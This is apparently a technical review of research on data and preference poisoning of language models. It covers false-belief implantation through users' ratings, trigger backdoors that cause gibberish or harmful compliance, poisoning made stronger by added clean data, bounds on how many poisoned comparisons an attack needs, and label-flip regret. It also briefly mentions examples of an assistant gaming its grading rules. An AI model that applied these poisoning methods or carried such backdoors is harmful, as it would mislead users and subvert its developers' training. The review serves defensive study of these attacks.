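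| False claim | Attacker | Chose the false option before training | Chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal exists | Privileged | 5% | 97% |
| A fictional animal exists | Prompts and ratings only | 5% | 51% |
| A fictional animal exists | Prompts and ratings, with the test question added to the prompt | 5% | 65% |
| Invented financial news | Prompts and ratings only | 34% | 81% |

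Random guessing would score 50% on these questions, so the 51% means that the model had stopped favouring the true answers but had not come to favour those that treat the animal as real. The privileged attack barely changed general ability, lowering the score on a short general-knowledge benchmark from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer who checked only such scores would have seen nothing wrong.

Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples about the invented news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time.

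Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. The privileged attacker got the false claim into 93% of answers, but when the attacker had only prompts and ratings, the model went back to its normal answers about the animal and the news. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Computer code was the exception, with the model leaving out a security check in 60% of its programs after training with the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The two kinds of test aren't fully comparable, because the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data for the open-ended ones to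 keep the model from collapsing.

Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack on the fictional animal with DPO, and the results were 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. These effects do not seem comparable to the original ones, though the paper describes them that way.

All the trained models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers simulated the pipeline, building the attacker's logs themselves and training on them without the filters, additional reward signals or pre-release tests that a company might use. A single attacker is also unlikely to supply 10% of all feedback to a popular chatbot. This matters if an attack needs a certain share of the data, but may not if it needs only a certain number of examples.

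### Does the number or the share matter?

For a restaurant's average rating, the share matters, but for language models the evidence is mixed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

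A likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it provides no evidence against the false association. Hillel and colleagues similarly attribute their own dilution result to ordinary feedback being mostly about other subjects. If many honest users had rated answers to the same question, their ratings would probably have counteracted the attack, but the experiments didn't test this.

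Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

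With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and there were none when the data were entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A similar test with examples of an assistant gaming its grading rules had a smaller effect. Under the prompt that accompanied those examples, 15.7% of answers were misaligned when 20% of the data were poisoned, compared with 6.7% when all of the data were poisoned.

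Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. Clean lists for other users show that it isn't the task. With P poisoned and N clean examples, the share of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up is

1/(1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

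q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task, and c measures how strongly it resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Share picked up |
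|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

The share can't exceed P/(P + c) however much clean data there is, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment. One of the models also learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone, which the formula doesn't explain.

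Other attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports one in which this share, rather than the number of poisoned examples, determined success. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr on preference data, in which a backdoor meant to work on any prompt failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

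Souly et al. and Clarke et al. both study fixed training sets, and neither trains on users' ratings. If a model is updated repeatedly, later clean data could gradually remove the effect of an attack. Souly et al. saw the effect fade slowly when they continued training on clean text. Clarke et al.'s results also suggest that a developer can't establish that a suspicious batch of ratings is safe by training a test model on that batch alone.

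### How many comparisons does it take to teach a policy?

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model follow a chosen policy. They assume a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The attacker picks weights ω that produce that policy, then adds comparisons until the reward model's best fit is ω.

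Let x be the lead that the target weights give to the preferred response in an added comparison. The comparison then pushes the fit towards ω with a strength of

x/(1 + exp(x))

This is never more than 0.278, which it reaches when x is about 1.28. If x is near zero, the two responses barely differ in the respect that matters, and if x is large, the target weights already predict the result with near certainty. The attacker's comparisons have to balance the regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ‖ω‖², and any pull from n honest comparisons. When each example is a single response to a prompt, each honest comparison pulls with a strength of at most 2‖ω‖. The attacker therefore never needs more than about

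(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖)/0.278

comparisons. If λ and the length of ω are both 1, four comparisons are enough when there are no honest data. With 10,000 honest comparisons, the limit is about 72,000.

The limit assumes that every honest comparison opposes the attacker as strongly as possible. If the mix of honest data stays steady and opposes the target, its total effect grows with n, so the attacker needs a certain share of the data. A fixed number of corrupted comparisons is enough, however large n becomes, if the honest data have no bearing on the target. The mixed experimental results are consistent with this.

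For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum, which is roughly

λ × (distance between the target's weights and the original model's)²/0.278 − n

The formula subtracts n because the existing data might happen to help the attacker. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, it gives 359 − n, so it rules nothing out once there are 359 honest comparisons. The bounds also suggest that DPO stays closer to the original model than RLHF does when the target is far away.

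These calculations assume a powerful attacker that knows everything about the learner and can write a pair of responses with any difference in features. The attack also consists of many copies of essentially the same comparison, which a developer could find by looking for duplicates.

An attacker who can't add comparisons may still be able to flip the labels on existing ones. With linear rewards, the labels affect the fitted reward model only through the summed features of the preferred responses. Two sets of flips that produce the same sum therefore have the same effect, and the attacker can choose the smaller set. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a malicious data set and finds one that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) looks for the fewest flips that bring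 a DPO-trained policy within a set distance of the attacker's target. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flips.

### Regret when someone flips the labels

In work on online preference learning, the learner receives new comparisons as it acts, and researchers can again measure its regret. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that acts for K episodes. After each one, a person compares the outcome with a fixed reference. A strong adversary sees the honest label and may flip it, up to C times in total, and the learner knows C. If the learner also knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is at most of order

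(d/s)√(K/α) + dC/(sα)

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms.

The first term is the loss incurred in learning from honest comparisons. It grows with d, the number of reward features, and shrinks as s increases, where s is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. The slope is small when one option is strongly preferred, as with click probabilities close to 0 or 1. The learner is judged by its average performance over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is the ordinary average when α = 1.

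The second term is the damage from the flips, each of which adds at most order d/(sα), regardless of the length of the run. As α shrinks, this term grows like 1/α, while the first grows only like 1/√α, because the damage from a false label can fall entirely on the worst outcomes. The table gives both terms for ten features, a million episodes and 100 flips, ignoring constants.

| Most lopsided preference | α | Cost of honest learning | Cost of the flips |
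|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 72% | 0.1 | 158,000 | 50,000 |

The learner protects itself by weighting labels by uncertainty, as He and colleagues do for linear bandits, and it sets each weight before seeing the label. In a small simulation with 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped labels, its regret was about 2,650, compared with about 5,400 for a learner that allowed for corruption but didn't use the weighting. A learner that ignored corruption could do better than both over so short a run, but it had no valid guarantee. With 80 flips, the true reward weights fell outside its confidence set in all ten trials.

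Asking more people can't remove a bias that they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets one label from each of M sources in every episode. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over the run. Their learner's regret is of order

√(K/M) + ω

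and no learner can do better, up to logarithms. With a million episodes and ω = 1,000, going from one source to 100 reduces this from 2,000 to 1,100, and further sources can never bring it below 1,000. A learner that pools all the labels as if they were unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, which here is a million. In OpenAI's case, users' liking for agreeable answers was probably a steady bias. If the bias affects a fixed share of comparisons, ω grows in proportion to K and the bound guarantees nothing, however many people rate the answers.

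Both papers' guarantees assume a learner that revises its plan after every episode and chooses what to try next. Ni and Lai's also assume known features and linear rewards. But a chatbot's developer retrains a neural network on large batches and can't choose what users ask. The developer also doesn't know how many ratings an attacker controls, so it can't supply C. Bose and colleagues' certificates don't close this gap, because they cover only a linear reward model.

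Ni and Lai's adversary can flip a label but can't choose what gets compared, whereas the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* writes the prompts and can pick a subject that nobody else asks about. Weighting by uncertainty would give the first ratings on such a subject little influence, but their influence would grow as the attacker added more ratings. The weighting would also slow learning from honest users who were the first to ask about a subject.
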